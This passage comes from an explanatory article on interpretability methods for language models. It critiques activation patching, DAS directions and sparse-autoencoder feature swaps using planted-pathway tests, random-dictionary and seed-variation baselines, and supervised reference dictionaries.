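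Their criticism of the fact experiments is stronger. The original researchers trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way only needs to produce one answer, so the test doesn't show that it would work on other facts.

The two groups agree about where GPT-2 stores the order of the names. In their replication, Wu and colleagues flipped about 70 per cent of predictions by patching a direction in the residual stream and 4 per cent by patching one in the MLP. The groups disagree about what a patch through a dormant route means. Wu and colleagues see it as a real fact about the network's structure. That view is reasonable if the claim is only that the direction can control the output, but the patch doesn't show how the model computes its answer on ordinary inputs.

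SAE features are less exposed to this problem than DAS directions because SAE training doesn't use the model's output. But an experimenter who measures thousands of features and keeps those with the largest effects is also searching for directions that change the output, so the whole-activation patch is a useful check for SAE features too.

### Activations outside the model's normal range

The diagonal patch in the first example produced the activation (0, 4), although the second coordinate is 0 on every ordinary input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that partial patches generally produce activations that do not occur on ordinary inputs.

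Suppose all of a model's natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce a point outside almost any region of natural activations, unless the region is a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measured the difference between natural and altered activations for SAE reconstructions, DAS, and patches built from average differences. In each case, this difference was larger than the difference between two samples of natural activations.

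Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. A patch may also change behaviour that the experimenter isn't measuring. Whether this is a problem depends on the claim, because a change with no effect on the final answer can still invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer.

Pernicious departures are hard to identify because nobody knows the correct mechanism in a real model. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) avoided this problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt but can switch on when a patch produces an unusual activation. Turning them off shows whether a successful patch depended on them.

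Distance from natural activations at the patched site was a poor warning sign that a patch had worked for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen measured how often a patch that succeeded through a planted pathway was farther from natural activations than one that succeeded genuinely, where 0.5 is chance. On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46. The patches that used the planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones, probably because a small change was enough to trigger that pathway.

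A test on later layers worked better. It reruns each patched model while keeping every later neuron within the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual. A variant that also checks for unusual combinations did better in some cases but was no better than chance on the pronoun task in Qwen.

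DAS often found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes relied mainly on pathways that push neurons out of range. On subject-verb agreement, the share was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2 but 47 to 76 per cent in Qwen. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activations in later layers cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly all to under 5 per cent.

In the unmodified models, no successful whole-activation patch relied heavily on out-of-range neurons, and at most 0.8 per cent of successful patches of other standard kinds did. The exception was a version of DAS that had to avoid the most important directions. On the agreement task in Qwen, 49 of its 154 successes relied on out-of-range neurons. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because without a planted pathway they can't confirm that the mechanism is wrong.

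These low rates suggest only that neurons seldom leave their individual ranges. In tests with planted pathways, the same check detected 80 to 94 per cent of cases where neurons left those ranges, but at most 2.6 per cent of cases where only the combination of activations was unusual. Feature swaps, which Liu and Chen didn't test, create new combinations by design. They also depart from natural activations in a different way from the Gaussian noise that damaged GPT-2's attention patterns, so results for one may not apply to the other.

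### Trained and random dictionaries

Drawing random features from a trained SAE varies the selection but keeps the dictionary fixed. To test whether training the dictionary improved the result, the experimenter replaces the trained dictionary with a random one and repeats the whole selection procedure.

Suppose an experimenter ranks features in both dictionaries by the same rule, swaps the top 20, and gets these changes in the logit difference:

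| Dictionary | Top 20 features | 20 random features |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Random | 2.8 | 0.4 |

The selected features in the trained dictionary have six times the effect of random ones, so the experiment would pass the usual baseline. But the same procedure works almost as well with an untrained dictionary. The ranking rule therefore accounts for most of the difference, and the result is little evidence that the SAE has found the model's own features. For a fair comparison, the two dictionaries should have the same size and the same number of active features per token.

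*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* begins with artificial data, where the true features are known. Each activation has 100 dimensions and combines about 20 of 3,200 possible features, some much more common than others. The researchers trained four types of SAE with the correct dictionary size and number of active features. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. All four found mainly the most common features.

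The failure isn't inevitable, since TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the true features when all were equally common. BatchTopK, a variant that lets the number of active features vary from token to token, found only 3 of the 3,200, despite explaining about 67 per cent of the variance. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the right features. The artificial features occur independently of each other, but real ones probably don't.

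The researchers then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and restricted what some of them could learn. One kind kept its random decoder directions fixed throughout training, and another kept its random encoder weights fixed. A third, called "soft-frozen", could change its decoder directions, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They tested causal editing with a swap much like a donor patch. The SAE encodes the token "Paris", and a trained mask chooses which feature strengths to replace with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages success on the changed fact and on the facts that should stay the same. With about 160 or more active features per token, the results for BatchTopK SAEs were roughly:

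| Dictionary | Editing score |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen random decoder | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen random encoder | 0.63 (at 160 active features) |

The paper's main comparison, 0.73 against 0.72, uses the soft-frozen SAE, which is only partly random. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so each can turn by about 37 degrees and reach a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen SAE has plenty of room to learn. The fully frozen SAEs are a cleaner test, and training improves on them, though by less than one might expect.

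The trained mask also improves the results of every dictionary. With 73,728 features to choose from, it can often find a combination that makes the edit work even if no single feature represents a country. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the individual features in the combination are meaningful.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presents these results as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a rejection of SAEs. There is evidence that training helps on other tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE codes to match corresponding items, such as statements in formal mathematics. The researchers decided in advance what performance from a random encoder of the same size and sparsity would undermine their claim. The trained SAE did significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. On formal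 mathematics, it led by 0.10 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 means always ranking the right match first. The random codes also did worse than the model's ordinary activations.

That is good evidence that trained features carry useful information, but matching items doesn't involve changing the model's computation. The random encoder was also a weaker baseline than the soft-frozen SAEs. Defending feature patching would require a similar comparison on patches, with the ranking rule rerun for each dictionary.

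A third kind of baseline randomises the language model itself. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, with either trained or random weights. Automatic descriptions of the features often scored about equally well for both. In later layers, however, features from the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those from the random models mostly still responded to only one or a few. The scores can therefore miss a real difference between the features. This baseline suits claims about what features represent, but not patching, because a random model has no correct answers for a patch to change.

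### Dependence on the training seed

Even a dictionary that beats random ones may give a result that another training run doesn't reproduce. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 dictionaries on a model of astronomical data. For each, the researchers built a direction from selected features and added it to the activations to restore information that the model had lost. All 15 directions beat a random direction of the same length, but 13 did worse than the difference between two average activations, which requires only a subtraction and no SAE. Among dictionaries of the same size and sparsity, results varied by up to 18.4 percentage points depending on the random seed that set the starting weights. Reconstruction quality didn't predict which dictionaries would do well.

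The 96 GPT-2 SAEs trained by Gerasimov and colleagues help to explain this. The average reappearance rate is 75 per cent, but few features are close to it. Most reappear in nearly all of the SAEs, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features fire on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. Automatic descriptions mention a substring for 38.9 per cent of unstable features and 11.3 per cent of stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the descriptions alone with 88 per cent accuracy. A feature described as responding to a word fragment therefore deserves extra suspicion, although the description doesn't prove that the feature is unstable.

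The unstable features from one SAE span roughly the same region of activation space as those from another, so they aren't simply noise. Each SAE divides that region differently, partly because the training objective may not favour a single division. *Methodological disaster zone*, an annotated song about interpretability research, points out that the usual sparsity penalty depends only on total strength. The penalty can therefore be the same whether one feature represents a concept or several share it.

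The choice of directions can change the result for a single feature. Suppose the donor's activation is (2, 0), the recipient's is (0, 0), and the output is the first coordinate. One SAE has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Another has (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both reconstruct the activations perfectly:

| Features swapped | First SAE | Second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 2 | 1 |
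| Second feature only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

One feature appears to carry the whole effect in the first SAE, while two features appear to share it equally in the second. Only the effect of the pair is the same in both. The first features of the two SAEs have a cosine similarity of 0.71, just above the 0.7 threshold that Gerasimov and colleagues use to count a feature as having reappeared. A matching feature in another SAE may therefore not have the same effect.

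*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the codes, or feature strengths, are often unstable between training runs, even in settings where the dictionaries of feature directions look fairly stable. It therefore calls an SAE identifiable if separate training runs give approximately the same dictionary and codes, apart from the features' order and sign. A donor swap needs both the dictionary and the codes to be stable because it copies feature strengths.

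The simplest check is to train several SAEs with different seeds, select features separately in each, and report how much the patch's effect varies. If the selected features differ but the effect stays similar, the result supports a claim about the region those features span, but not about any one feature. Measuring effects at the same tokens also matters, since Noël found that some apparent differences between SAEs came from measuring at different positions.

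When the question depends on individual features, another option is to build an SAE from stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But stable features aren't necessarily the model's own units, because all the runs may share the same errors. Results on the artificial data suggest this, since three types of SAE found the common features but missed nearly all of the rare ones.

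### Comparing features with known answers

Random baselines show what a patch can achieve without the right features, but it also helps to know what a good set of features could achieve. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) provides such a reference for GPT-2 small's two-name task. Earlier work had identified three relevant properties of each sentence: the right name, the repeated name, and which comes first. Makelov, Lange and Nanda use these properties as labels to build a supervised dictionary, with one vector for each value of each property.

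The vector for a value is the average activation over sentences with that value, minus the average over all sentences. Suppose, for example, that the overall average is (2, 1), the average when the correct name is "Mary" is (3, 1), and the average when it is "John" is (1, 2). The vector for "Mary" is then (1, 0) and the vector for "John" is (−1, 1). To change John to Mary, the experimenter subtracts John's vector and adds Mary's, which moves the activation by (2, −1). An SAE feature swap at the same place can then be judged by how closely its effect on the output matches the effect of this edit.

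Makelov and colleagues also test whether the dictionary leaves out anything the task needs. They first replace activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measure how much of the logit difference remains. They then keep only the average activation and the error term. If the model still does the task well in the second test, the dictionary has missed useful information. Neither test requires the SAE to find the same vectors as the supervised dictionary, so an SAE that divides the information differently can still score well.

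The SAEs contained interpretable features for the task, and newer types, such as TopK, were competitive with the supervised dictionary at controlling the model. But these competitive SAEs had been trained on the task's own sentences. The general-purpose SAEs that most experimenters download also have to represent everything else in ordinary text. The researchers also saw SAEs split what seemed to be one concept into many features, in which case swapping any one of them would understate the concept's effect.

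The quality of a supervised dictionary depends on which properties the experimenter chooses to label. Makelov and colleagues found that this choice strongly affected how well the vectors approximated the activations, and they had years of work on this circuit to guide them. For a less familiar task, a weak result might mean either that the SAE is poor or that the experimenter chose the wrong properties.

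The MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues covers more tasks and models. In one part, a method has to find where the model represents a hypothesized intermediate quantity, such as the digit carried in an addition. The benchmark then swaps that representation between two inputs and checks whether the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. DAS did best, and SAE features did no better than the ordinary coordinates of the activation, which need no dictionary.

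This doesn't contradict the two-name results, because MIB used general-purpose SAEs, but it is a strong reason to include ordinary coordinates as a baseline. If swapping the same number of coordinates works as well as swapping SAE features, the SAE may make the result easier to interpret, but it hasn't made the patch more effective.

DAS's high score also calls for some caution because DAS uses labelled examples and trains directly for the kind of output change that the benchmark measures, while an SAE learns its features without either. The planted-pathway experiments show that DAS can produce the right answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Testing on new inputs catches directions that fit only the training examples, but not a dormant pathway that works on those inputs too.
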